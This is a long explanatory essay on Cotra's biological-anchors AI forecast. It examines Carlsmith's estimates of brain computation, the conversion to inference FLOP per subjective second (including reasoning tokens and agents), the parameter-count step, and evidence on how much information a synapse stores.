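The limit method estimates an upper bound on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat that depends only on temperature, about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. Anders Sandberg used a somewhat smaller minimum in a 2016 paper and got about 2e22. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, these numbers are also upper bounds on the brain's FLOP/s.

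The brain probably operates far below the ceiling set by its energy use. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that cells and synapses use 1e5 to 1e8 times the minimum energy. If this held throughout the brain, it would process roughly 7e13 to 7e16 bits per second, close to Carlsmith's mechanistic range, although bits and FLOP are different units. The ceiling does not strictly limit the FLOP needed to imitate the brain, because a physical process that erases few bits can still take many FLOP to simulate. Carlsmith did not consider the argument for the ceiling airtight, but he thought it unlikely that a computer would need more FLOP than the ceiling allows.

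The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast information moves around it. AI Impacts measured this speed in traversed edges per second, a benchmark of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a network, and estimated 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 for the brain. The handful of supercomputers it examined performed about 600 FLOP/s for each traversed edge per second. The same ratio gives about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

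This estimate adds less independent evidence than it seems to. The brain's traversed edges are spikes through synapses, and multiplying AI Impacts' own count of 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by its firing rates of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second reproduces the range exactly. The method therefore repeats the central calculation but replaces 1 to 100 FLOP per spike with 600, which reflects how engineers balance computation and communication in supercomputers. The brain may have far more connections relative to its computation than a supercomputer does. Carlsmith mentioned these figures but had not vetted them.

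### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith found it plausible that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He thought 1e15 is more likely than not enough, and put the chance that more than 1e21 is needed at under 10%. He found the arguments that less computation is enough stronger than the arguments that more is necessary. In 2020, ten V100 chips could reach 1e15 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, at 4e17, exceeded the whole range.

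Others had expected much higher numbers. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a brain into a computer), participants put the necessary level of detail somewhere between simulating spiking neurons, which would take about 1e18 FLOP/s, and simulating the cells' chemistry, which would take about 1e25 FLOP/s. They were answering a harder question, since an emulation has to reproduce how the brain works as well as what it can do. The participants also had a particular interest in emulation.

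A range of four orders of magnitude matters a great deal to Cotra's forecast because F and P in her formula both depend on the brain figure. With α at about 0.8, a brain figure ten times higher makes training take about 60 times as much computation.

### A deep network for one neuron

The most direct challenge to the simple models comes from dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. These models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body, but dendrites can also combine signals on the way and produce their own spikes. Recordings in live animals have found dendrites spiking five to ten times as often as the cell body.

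Beniaguev and colleagues, in a study first released in 2019 and published in 2021, asked how large an artificial network must be to stand in for one neuron. They fed random spikes through 1,278 inputs into a detailed computer simulation of a cortical pyramidal cell, then trained networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each and read a stretch of recent input at every step. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.99 on predicting spikes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

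That network does about 1e7 multiplications and 1e7 additions per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 1e11 neurons the total is 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure. Beniaguev and colleagues traced the difficulty to the NMDA receptor, a type of channel at synapses whose slow, voltage-dependent currents make inputs interact. When they removed those currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

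The study doesn't establish that every neuron computes as much as a seven-layer network. The target was itself a simulation, and nobody knows how faithful such simulations are to living cells. The network's size is also only an upper limit, because a better search might find a smaller one, as the researchers expected. They required the network to reproduce the exact voltage and spike times, although the brain may need only a neuron's average firing rate. Simpler models have done well on looser targets. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variation in a detailed pyramidal-cell model with a network of only two layers.

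The size of a predictor is also weak evidence of what the predicted system can do. Forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach a real pyramidal cell a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. The total of 2e21 FLOP/s is also doubtful because it is within a factor of four of the Landauer ceiling. To perform that much useful computation, the brain would have to be far more efficient than measurements suggest, since real neurons seem to use at least 100,000 times the minimum energy.

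Carlsmith also argued from the shape of dendrites that their processing takes only modest computation. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested that dendrites mostly add up groups of inputs and apply a simple non-linear step to each sum. Because dendrites form a branching tree, there can be no more of these steps than inputs. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per non-linear step, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOP as a single unit and 1,120 FLOP with ten branches that each process 100 inputs. Even with as many branches as inputs, it needs only about eleven times as many FLOP as the single unit.

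The comparison assumes that the model processes every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's budget includes only the computation triggered by spikes. If the computer also had to update 100 branches per neuron every millisecond, the branches alone would take 1e17 FLOP/s, which is the top of his range but still 20,000 times below the figure implied by the seven-layer network. Dendrites are therefore a good reason to take the upper part of his range seriously, but a much weaker reason to go above it.

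### One FLOP or a thousand per synapse

People who accept about 1e14 synapses still disagree over how much computation each one does per second. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain's efficiency, puts it at about 1 low-precision operation, because each synapse receives about one spike a second and a spike needs one operation. This gives a total of 1e14 operations per second. He considers Carlsmith's allowance of 100 FLOP per spike poorly justified, since it rests largely on Sarpeshkar's outlying estimate and is otherwise padding. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, was content to defer to Carlsmith's central figure. When pressed for his own, he guessed less than 1 FLOP per spike if programmers adapted the brain's algorithm to silicon chips.

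David "davidad" Dalrymple, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith interviewed, estimates that the brain performs about 1e17 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 per synapse. He bases this on the computation needed for learning. Whether a synapse grows stronger or weaker can depend on the order and spacing of spikes within about 10 milliseconds, and many chemical processes inside the cell seem to take part. He treats each small compartment of the neuron as a system of about ten variables that change about 100 times a second in ways no simple formula captures, which gives about 1,000 updates per second.

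The usual reply to arguments that chemistry inside cells adds to the brain's computation is that it works too slowly to affect what a neuron does in the next fraction of a second. Davidad accepts this for ordinary signalling but points out that it does not apply to learning, where slow processes are to be expected. Carlsmith also concedes that a synapse may change only rarely while the variables that determine the change need constant updating.

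The dispute is over whether all this chemistry does something that a learning rule requiring less computation could not. One piece of evidence favours Byrnes and Cannell. Standard artificial networks store one number per connection and tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Benna and Fusi proposed in 2016 that real synapses avoid this by keeping several variables that change at different speeds. When Kaplanis and colleagues added a version of this to learning programs in 2018, with 30 extra variables per connection, the programs forgot less and took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. So a synapse can have a complex internal state without multiplying the computation by anything like a thousand. But the experiment used small networks, and the brain may learn in ways that no existing program does.

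For the neural network anchors, the disagreement matters less than the factor of a thousand suggests, because F measures the computation needed for inference, and Davidad said that his estimate would be much lower for inference alone, without learning and memory. The extra computation that he attributes to learning bears more directly on Cotra's lifetime anchor, which counts all the computation a brain performs while it grows up. At 1e17 FLOP/s, its starting point would rise from 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. Inference and learning can't be separated completely, though, since some of the faster changes at synapses may support working memory, which a person uses in almost any job.

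## From brain computation to AI inference cost per subjective second

Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is a rate, and a brain works at only one speed. Cotra points out that a trained network has a fixed parameter count and a fixed number of FLOP per forward pass, but researchers usually choose how many passes to run each second.

### One model at several speeds

OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. At two FLOP per parameter, it uses about 3.5e11 FLOP per token. It therefore needs 3.5e11 FLOP/s to produce one token a second and 1.75e13 FLOP/s to produce 50. The higher speed brings it fifty times closer to the brain's rate without changing the model or its answers. FLOP per token doesn't depend on speed, but it can't be compared with anything in the brain because brains don't work in tokens.

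To compare a language model's inference cost with the brain's computation, we can define a subjective second as the text a person reads in one second, which is three or four words. English text has about four tokens for every three words, so this comes to four or five tokens. GPT-3 uses 1.4e12 to 1.8e12 FLOP to process them, or roughly 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, however fast the chips run. That is about a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computation per second.

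The result depends on which human activity we match the model's speed to. By Cotra's figures, people speak about 2.5 words a second and type slightly more than one, so GPT-3 would need about a quarter as much computation per subjective second if we matched it to typing. A model that plays a fast game might need one forward pass per action. The average human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots get closer to 100, which would mean 4 to 10 passes a second. These choices change F by less than a factor of ten, much less than the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range for the brain.

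Speed still matters for training. Cotra expected that a model trained on the longest horizons would have to run thousands of forward passes a second, or training would take too long. One attempt at a task that lasts a billion subjective seconds takes 32 years at human speed and about 12 days at a thousand times human speed. Ordinary hardware may not be that fast. A typical language model has around 100 layers, and each needs at least two matrix multiplications, which apply the layer's parameters to its inputs and run one after the other. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a chip needs about 100 microseconds for each multiplication to work efficiently. A forward pass then takes at least 20 milliseconds, which allows at most 50 tokens a second, about ten times human reading speed. At that speed, the 32-year attempt would take about three years.

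### From 1e15 to 1e16

Cotra's central value for F is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the 1e15 figure for the brain. She adjusted the brain's figure because she needed to know how much computation a network built with 2020 methods would use to do the brain's work. The brain's computation doesn't change as algorithms improve, so the unadjusted figure would have given the same answer in 1980 as in 2020.

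Nobody could measure this, so she weighed several kinds of evidence. One was Paul Christiano's comparisons between artefacts and their natural counterparts, in which the artefact typically needs 100 to 1,000 times more energy or mass for the same performance. For example, a dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages about 170 watts. Christiano guessed that kidneys use about half a watt, some 340 times less. He also compared the V100 chip, which he credited with 5e13 FLOP/s on 300 watts, with a brain that does 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, which makes the brain 300 times more efficient. He thought the true gap was about ten times smaller, partly because the chip moves more data per operation and uses more precise numbers than the brain seems to need.

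Comparisons between AI models and animals suggested a smaller gap. Cotra saw a match between AlphaStar and a bee, whose brain does about as much computation, and thought GPT-3 was more sophisticated than a bee. If those judgements are right, the algorithms of 2020 were not far behind evolution's.

Natural selection had a very long time to improve brains, but human designers can plan ahead and copy what evolution found. Cotra thought these points roughly cancelled out. Her last consideration was that a transformative model, such as a virtual office worker, needs only some of the many skills that evolution gave the brain for life in the ancestral environment. She guessed that this lowers the requirement by about one order of magnitude.

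If artefacts are two or three orders of magnitude worse and the smaller task reduces that by one, the gap is one or two orders, and the animal comparisons favour the lower end. Cotra raised the median by one order of magnitude and widened the standard deviation by two, without using a formula to combine the evidence. The wider standard deviation reflects her low confidence in the adjustment.

### Kidneys, leaves and algorithms

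In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Scott Alexander shared an objection from David Schneider-Joseph, who had commented on Alexander's review of how Cotra's forecast fared. Schneider-Joseph wrote that Cotra estimated artificial systems to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, from reference points such as dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the V100's FLOP per watt. He argued that most of these had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

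Cotra made the transformative model one order of magnitude larger than the brain. A gap of 2.5 orders would overstate her allowance by a factor of about 30. The 2.5 figure most likely describes the general gap Christiano found, since it is the middle of the two to three orders by which he found artefacts typically fall short. That gap was one of the things Cotra considered.

The objection holds against the general gap, whatever weight Cotra gave it. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had used the same kidneys and leaves to judge how far that year's algorithms fell short of the brain. The forecaster would have reached the same training requirement as Cotra, but applied it to the algorithms of 2000. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the requirement every two or three years, so the earlier forecast for 2020 would be 100 to 1,000 times lower than Cotra's, only because it was made 20 years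 earlier.

Schneider-Joseph's claim needs a small correction for chips. Christiano noted that in 2000 a Celeron processor delivered 5e8 FLOP/s on 20 watts, thousands of times less per watt than a V100, and he put the real improvement at about three orders of magnitude. A forecaster in 2000 would therefore have found a much wider gap between chips and brains. But the comparison still doesn't give Cotra what she needed, because it measures the energy a chip uses per FLOP. She needed the number of FLOP a network uses to do a given piece of work, which a more efficient chip doesn't change.

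The animal comparisons depend on the date, since a program from 2000 with as much computation as a bee's brain would have looked much less capable than AlphaStar. They are also her weakest evidence. In Shor's test the 2019 network needed far less computation than the bee, so an allowance based on this evidence alone might be zero or negative.

Without the extra order of magnitude, the median training cost of each neural network anchor would fall by a factor of about 60, which would have made Cotra's forecast earlier. Faster algorithmic progress would also have made it earlier. She assumed 30% a year, while Astral Codex Ten puts the rate at 200%. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

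### Hidden tokens

When Cotra wrote, a language model did one forward pass for each token it read or wrote, and its user saw all of the text. Reasoning models, which AI companies began selling in 2024, first work through the problem in a long chain of tokens, usually hidden from the user. Suppose one of them writes 10,000 hidden tokens on a problem that takes a person ten minutes. That is about 17 tokens for every second the person would have worked. If the model is the size of GPT-3, it uses about 6e12 FLOP per human second, three or four times as much as when it reads at human speed.

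Whether F has risen depends on what the hidden tokens are. If they are data, four or five of them still make up a subjective second and F is unchanged, but the model has taken 33 to 42 subjective minutes on a ten-minute problem. If they are internal work, like a person's thoughts between reading a question and answering it, the natural unit is a second of human working time, and F has risen.

Human working time matches the brain's compute figure better. Somebody who stares at a chess position for ten minutes takes in almost no new data, but their brain keeps working and performs the equivalent of about 6e17 FLOP. The 10,000-token chain takes 3.5e15 FLOP, about 170 times less. This ratio does not depend on how we define the subjective second.

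The drawback is that F then stops being a property of the model. It varies with the problem and with the length of the chain, as these figures for a model of GPT-3's size on a ten-minute problem show:

| Tokens processed | Tokens per human second | FLOP per human second |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (a slow reading pace) | 4 | 1.4e12 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 6e12 |
| 100,000 | 170 | 6e13 |
| 1,700,000 | 2,800 | 1e15 |

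With 1.7 million tokens, a model of 2020 size reaches Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Token counts this high weaken the link between F and network size. Cotra could convert between the two because she assumed that a transformative model at human speed runs at most about ten forward passes a second. If it can run thousands, a large network that generates few tokens can have the same F as a small one that generates many. Even the modest chain of 10,000 tokens makes a difference. At 1e16 FLOP per human second, a model that handles four tokens a second can use 2.5e15 FLOP on each, but one that handles 17 can use only 6e14.

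It is also unclear how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought. The Hacker News commenter joshjob42 describes a forecast that assumes people think at about 15 tokens a second. At that rate, ten minutes of thought is 9,000 tokens, and the reasoning model in the example has no overhead. The commenter equates 15 tokens with about ten words, and ten words a second with a college graduate's reading speed, which is more than twice the speed Cotra used. But reading speed measures how fast people take in text, and nobody has shown that thought proceeds at the same pace. The commenter also considers a hypothetical dense model with 100 trillion parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses. It would use 2e14 FLOP per token, or 3e15 FLOP per second at 15 tokens a second, which is between the brain's 1e15 and Cotra's 1e16.

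Reasoning also complicates the training formula, which uses a single value of F throughout training. A model learning to predict ordinary text writes no hidden chain, so a subjective second of that training takes only the four or five passes needed to read the words. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training adjusts its parameters according to its success, every attempt includes the whole chain. If a subjective second means a second of human working time, F is higher in reinforcement learning than in text prediction. If the hidden tokens count as data, F stays the same but each attempt takes more subjective seconds, so the chain increases H instead. The total is the same under either method, as long as the chain is counted only once.

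### Agents, video and many copies

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running programs and acting on the results. The amount it reads bears little relation to what a person would read for the same task. Suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 20,000 to finish a job that takes a programmer an hour. It has processed 61 tokens for each second of the programmer's hour. By the original definition, it has used 12 to 15 subjective hours on a one-hour job, because it read every line where the programmer would have searched for the relevant ones and skimmed the rest. F per subjective second is still well defined for such an agent, but it no longer indicates how much computation an hour of human work takes.

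Video seems easier to convert, because one second of footage is one second of human experience. The computation per second still depends on how many frames the designer feeds in and their resolution. The image classifier that Carlsmith scaled up from would need six times as much computation at sixty frames a second as at ten. If the film has subtitles, a viewer takes in words and pictures at once, so the model's computation for that second has to include both.

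The comparison with video also shows how narrow a subjective second is when measured in text. While a person reads four words, the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s also supports seeing the page, hearing the room and sitting upright, but a language model's subjective second contains only the words. Cotra's allowance for skills that a transformative model does not need covers some of this difference, but the allowance is a guess, and nobody knows what share of the brain's computation goes into reading.

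The unit is clear when copies work separately, since a thousand copies at human speed do the work of a thousand people and use a thousand times F. It becomes ambiguous when copies share one job. Suppose a hundred copies of the GPT-3-sized reasoning model each write 10,000 tokens on the same ten-minute problem, and a program keeps the best answer. Each copy uses only 6e12 FLOP per human second, but together they use about 6e14, more than half of the brain's figure.

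Estimating how large a network somebody has to train requires the cost of a single copy, which is the role of F in Cotra's formula. Whether the system is cheaper than a human worker depends on the cost of all hundred copies. Extra copies also don't make each chain faster to write. At 50 tokens a second, a chain takes 200 seconds whether one copy is running or a hundred.

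## From inference cost to a parameter count

Cotra needed a parameter count as well as an inference cost, because the scaling law in her formula gives the amount of training data as a function of parameters. She started with computation because she considers it more fundamental. Any two programs can be compared by how much computation they use, even if one was written mostly by programmers and the other was produced mostly by training.

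To get P, she divided F by the number of FLOP that a network performs per parameter per second. That number is the FLOP per parameter in one forward pass times the number of passes per second.

### FLOP per parameter in one pass

In each pass, a dense layer, where every input connects to every output, does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, whatever its size. Some papers count the two as a single operation, which gives 1 operation per parameter.

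A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image classifiers, applies the same small filters, each perhaps a three-by-three grid of numbers, at every position in the picture. If there are 10,000 positions, each parameter takes part in 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 additions. Most of a classifier's parameters are in its later layers, where the picture has shrunk to a grid of a few dozen positions, so the average FLOP per parameter over the whole network is much lower. ResNet-152 needs about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture, by Carlsmith's figure, and has about 60 million parameters, so its ratio is around 170. A larger picture raises the ratio because the same filters cover more positions.

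GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, which apply their parameters to each token separately, so their ratio is close to 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Transformers also use attention, a step in which each token gathers information from earlier ones. The parameters in attention layers, about a third of GPT-3's total, also require 2 FLOP each. But comparing each token with the earlier ones and combining the results adds computation without adding parameters. In a network with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, with 12,288 numbers to represent each token), doing this for 2,000 earlier tokens adds about 1e10 FLOP to the 3.5e11 that the parameters require, or 3%. If the network processed 200,000 earlier tokens in the same way, this would add about 9e11 FLOP and raise the ratio to about 7.

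Cotra estimated that the ratio is between 1 and 100 for typical architectures. She described this as a rough empirical relationship and noted that the ratio stays roughly constant as researchers scale up a given type of network. The models with ratios above 100 are mostly pure image classifiers, which she thought less representative of a transformative model than language models or models trained by reinforcement learning. That reasoning also weakens the case for values near 100, since the language models of 2020 were near the bottom of her range.

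### Passes per second

A trained network can run at many speeds, so Cotra asked how many passes per second it would need to work at human speed. She expected that 0.1 to 10 passes per second would be enough, for three reasons.

The average synapse in the brain transmits a spike about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a parameter is broadly analogous to a synapse, the network should use each parameter about that often. Language gives a second estimate, because a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes per second to keep up with human typing, speech or reading. A third comes from human reaction times, assuming each pass produces one action.

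Language implies roughly 1 to 5 passes per second and reaction time implies 4 to 10, so only the firing rate of synapses supports the part of the range below 1. The first two arguments are about keeping pace with a person, while the synapse argument depends on an analogy between parameters and synapses that Cotra offered only loosely. Without the synapse argument, the range would be 1 to 10.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a much shorter set of calculations that draws heavily on Cotra's report, uses a single pass per second for another reason, which is that one second of brain activity is probably long enough for a complete step of thought. A model that could match the brain over one second could then produce longer chains of reasoning by feeding its results back in and repeating the step.

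### From 1e13 to 1e17 parameters

Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second has between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 10 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 1e15 parameters. Alexander used roughly these numbers in his simplified version of the calculation on Astral Codex Ten.

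Cotra chose a somewhat higher ratio. She shifted her whole probability distribution for F down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, dividing every value by about 30. This centred the distribution for P on about 3e14.

| Assumption | FLOP per parameter per second | Parameters if F is 1e16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per pass, 0.1 passes per second | 0.1 | 1e17 |
| Dense transformer at 4 tokens per second | 8 | 1.25e15 |
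| Middle of Cotra's range | 10 | 1e15 |
| Cotra's fixed shift | about 30 | 3e14 |
| 100 FLOP per pass, 10 passes per second | 1,000 | 1e13 |

Cotra named transformers as the kind of architecture she was scaling up, so the dense transformer is the natural case to check. It uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which at four tokens per second, roughly a person's reading speed, comes to 8 FLOP per parameter per second. An F of 1e16 then implies 1.25e15 parameters, about four times Cotra's central figure of 3e14. With α at 0.8, training takes about three times as much compute. The difference is small by the standards of these estimates, but it shows that Cotra's figure does not come from simply scaling up GPT-3 to run on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

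A dense transformer would reach Cotra's ratio of 30 at 15 tokens per second, or at four tokens per second if attention to a very long text raised its computation to about 7 FLOP per parameter per token. Reasoning models can exceed 15 tokens per second if F counts computation per second of the time a person would take on the same task. If a model used 10,000 hidden tokens on a problem that takes a person ten minutes, an F of 1e16 would allow it about 3e14 parameters. With 100,000 hidden tokens, it could have only about 3e13. Cotra's central figure may therefore suit reasoning models better than the models available when she wrote, though she did not choose it for that reason.

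*Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives a range of 1e12 to 1e16 parameters. It fixes the ratio at 10 FLOP per parameter per second and varies the brain's computation from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, without Cotra's extra order of magnitude for less efficient designs. Cotra's range of 1e13 to 1e17 parameters also spans four orders of magnitude, but it holds F at 1e16 and varies only the ratio. Someone unsure of both the brain's computation and the ratio would need a wider range than either.

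### What the fixed shift leaves out

Cotra said that she used a fixed shift for simplicity, but it discards the four orders of magnitude of uncertainty that she had just found in the ratio. In her model, a network with an F of 1e16 always has 3e14 parameters, although she had argued that it could have 1e13 or 1e17.

We can see how much this matters by writing R for the FLOP per parameter per second, so that P is F divided by R. The training formula becomes:

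**Train FLOP = H × K × F^(1+α) ÷ R^α**

With α at 0.8, varying R across its full range changes the training cost by a factor of 10^3.2, or about 1,600. On its own, that is a large uncertainty to leave out, but uncertainty about F has a greater effect because the formula raises F to the power 1.8. Suppose that F has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and that R is independent of F and equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty about F then gives the training cost a standard deviation of 3.6 orders of magnitude, and adding the uncertainty about R raises it only to about 3.7. The standard deviations don't simply add, because a large error in one quantity will often coincide with a small or opposite error in the other.

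So the fixed shift has little effect on the overall width of Cotra's forecast, but it matters more to anyone using the parameter count by itself. On the same assumptions, the standard deviation of P should be about 2.3 orders of magnitude, and the fixed shift leaves it at 2. The gap would widen as neuroscientists learned more. If they established exactly how much computation the brain performs and how much a network needs to match it, Cotra's model would give an exact parameter count, while the true count would still be uncertain by a factor of 10,000. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar complaint about Cotra's use of single values elsewhere in her model, for the rates at which computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

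The shift also makes P proportional to F. That is reasonable if F is high because the network is large. But F can also be high because the network runs more passes per second, and then the parameter count need not change. Cotra's model assumes a larger network in both cases. If F is ten times higher than she thought, her formula makes training take about 60 times as much computation, whereas with a fixed number of parameters it would take only ten times as much.

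### Why researchers might raise the ratio

The middle of Cotra's range was 10 FLOP per parameter per second, but she moved to 30 because she expected researchers to raise the ratio if they could, since networks with fewer parameters need less data. If a network did the same computation with a tenth of the parameters, F would stay the same, but the number of data points would fall by a factor of 10^0.8, or about six, and so would the compute needed for training.

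One way to do this is to use each parameter several times in a pass. For example, a designer could send each token through the same ten layers ten times. This takes as much computation as a hundred different layers but needs a tenth of the parameters.

There are two reasons to doubt that the saving is so easy to achieve. The incentive existed well before 2020, yet GPT-3 did about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Researchers also fitted the scaling laws to ordinary networks, in which parameters and computation grow together, so the laws don't show whether a network that reuses its parameters would need less data or would perform worse.

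In principle, the ratio has no upper limit. Cotra's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers wrote a formula for judging positions, and the system analysed thousands of games between masters to set numbers in it, such as how much a safe king is worth compared with more space in the centre. During play, it searched around 200 million positions per second, so it could use the same small set of numbers millions of times for a single move. Most of its skill came from the search that its programmers had designed, and very little from the values that it learned. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Google's GShard, have unusually low ratios because they use only a small fraction of their parameters on each pass.

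The genome anchor assumes that a transformative model would have an F of 1e16 with only 750 million parameters, an extreme ratio of about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra was sceptical that researchers could design such a network within a few years. The designers of an ordinary network don't need to know much about how the brain works, because training can set each connection separately. With over a million times fewer parameters, the design would be much closer to ordinary programming, and somebody would have to supply the missing knowledge. She also doubted that existing training methods could search effectively among such compact designs. Her strongest argument was that very high ratios would save so much computation that researchers would already have been using them if they were easy to combine with good results.

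She also argued against the genome anchor using her hypothetical model that learns new video games. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. If the number of parameters in the genome determined the cost of learning to learn, training the video-game model would cost two or three million dollars, rather than the $200 million she estimated for an ordinary network. Nobody had built such a model by 2020, which she considered substantial evidence against the anchor.

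However, this example is a poor test of extreme ratios. With an F of 1e11, a model with 750 million parameters does only about 130 FLOP per parameter per second, four times as many as her ordinary network. Most of the saving comes instead from her assumption of one data point per parameter, when her scaling law would require nearly 30. Under the scaling law, training the smaller model would cost about $80 million, and it is much less surprising that nobody has spent that much on a program that plays video games.

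### Close to the number of synapses

Cotra's central figure of 3e14 parameters falls within the estimated range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses in the human brain. She did not set out to match the synapse count; the conversion relies on a ratio observed in artificial networks, and Epoch AI points out that the neural network anchors do not really correspond to any biological process. Synapses enter this step only through the firing-rate argument for passes per second. The estimate for a dense transformer that reads four tokens per second does not use that argument, yet it gives 1.25e15 parameters, only slightly above the synapse range.

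Yet the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because F was itself calculated from the synapse count. The middle of the ranges in Carlsmith's main estimate is about 3e14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, or about 3 FLOP per synapse per second. Cotra multiplied the brain's total by ten to get F, then divided by 30 to get P. Together these steps divide by 3, which cancels the 3 FLOP per synapse almost exactly and gives back Carlsmith's 3e14. If he had counted ten times as many synapses, she would have ended up with ten times as many parameters.

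The agreement depends on how often networks use their parameters, which could have turned out differently. If ordinary networks did a million FLOP per parameter per second, the same calculation would have given 1e10 parameters, about 1/30,000 of the number of synapses in the brain.

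## Whether a synapse is equivalent to a network parameter

Cotra's central figure of 3e14 parameters is close to the number of synapses in the brain. Equating a synapse with a parameter could mean that the two store about the same amount of information, that they do about the same amount of computation each time a signal passes through, or that a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be about as capable as a person. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Parameter count alone doesn't determine capability, since a network has the same number of parameters before and after training but can do useful things only once it is trained.

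### What a synapse stores

A synapse that could only be weak or strong would store one bit of information, and one with 32 reliably different strengths would store five. Synapses vary in size, and larger ones are stronger, but some of the variation is accidental. Neuroscientists therefore have to find out how small a difference in size can still carry information.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, compared pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes from the same cell, so if activity sets a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets strengths.

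The researchers reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories, from electron microscope images. With images from two more rats, they found 17 pairs of synapses. They measured the volume of each synapse's dendritic spine head, which is a good guide to the synapse's strength. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the volume was about 8% of the mean, while the largest head in the whole block had 60 times the volume of the smallest. At that precision, one spine head has to be about 17% larger than another before an ideal observer can tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. It takes 26 steps of 17% to cover a factor of 60, which gives 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits.

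Later work has mostly lowered this figure. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) sorted the spine heads from the same block into non-overlapping bins and counted 24 sizes. That gives 4.6 bits if all sizes are equally common, and 4.1 bits at the observed frequencies. The standard error on that count is more than 5, because the bin width depends on only ten pairs.

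Synapses in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, seem to store less. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, counted 6.5 sizes there, or 2.7 bits. Half an hour after stimulating the tissue to strengthen its synapses, they counted 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. But in the unstimulated tissue, paired synapses were no more alike than synapses matched at random, so the 2.7 bits may reflect how varied the sizes are rather than how precisely activity sets them. A re-analysis, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, puts the unstimulated tissue at five sizes, or 2 bits.

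The strongest evidence against a high estimate of the information stored per synapse comes from the cortex, which matters more for the work a transformative model would do. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, mapped the connections among 334 cells in a mouse's visual cortex and found 160 cases in which exactly two synapses joined the same two cells. The sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is either small or large, with continuous variation within each type. Both synapses were small in about half the cases and both large in a third, but the continuous part of their sizes showed little or no correlation. If neural activity explains the similarity between the two synapses, it has stored at most one bit in each.

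Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation is spontaneous fluctuation, but they allow that signals confined to one stretch of a branch could produce it, in which case it could hold information too. The two types also no longer appeared in the data when the researchers included axons from unidentified cells.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected spine measurements from several mammals, including human cortex, and calculated 2.3 to 3.5 bits per spine from volumes and surface areas. Their method measures how much spine sizes vary, and random fluctuation adds variation just as learning does. A range of 1 to 4.7 bits per synapse therefore seems defensible for synaptic strength alone, though the upper figure comes from 17 pairs of synapses in rats.

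### What a parameter stores

Developers often train large models with 16-bit parameters, but a network cannot use most of that precision to store data. Counting the 65,536 values each parameter can take, as Bartol and colleagues counted spine sizes, would therefore overstate its capacity at 16 bits, over three times their estimate for a synapse.

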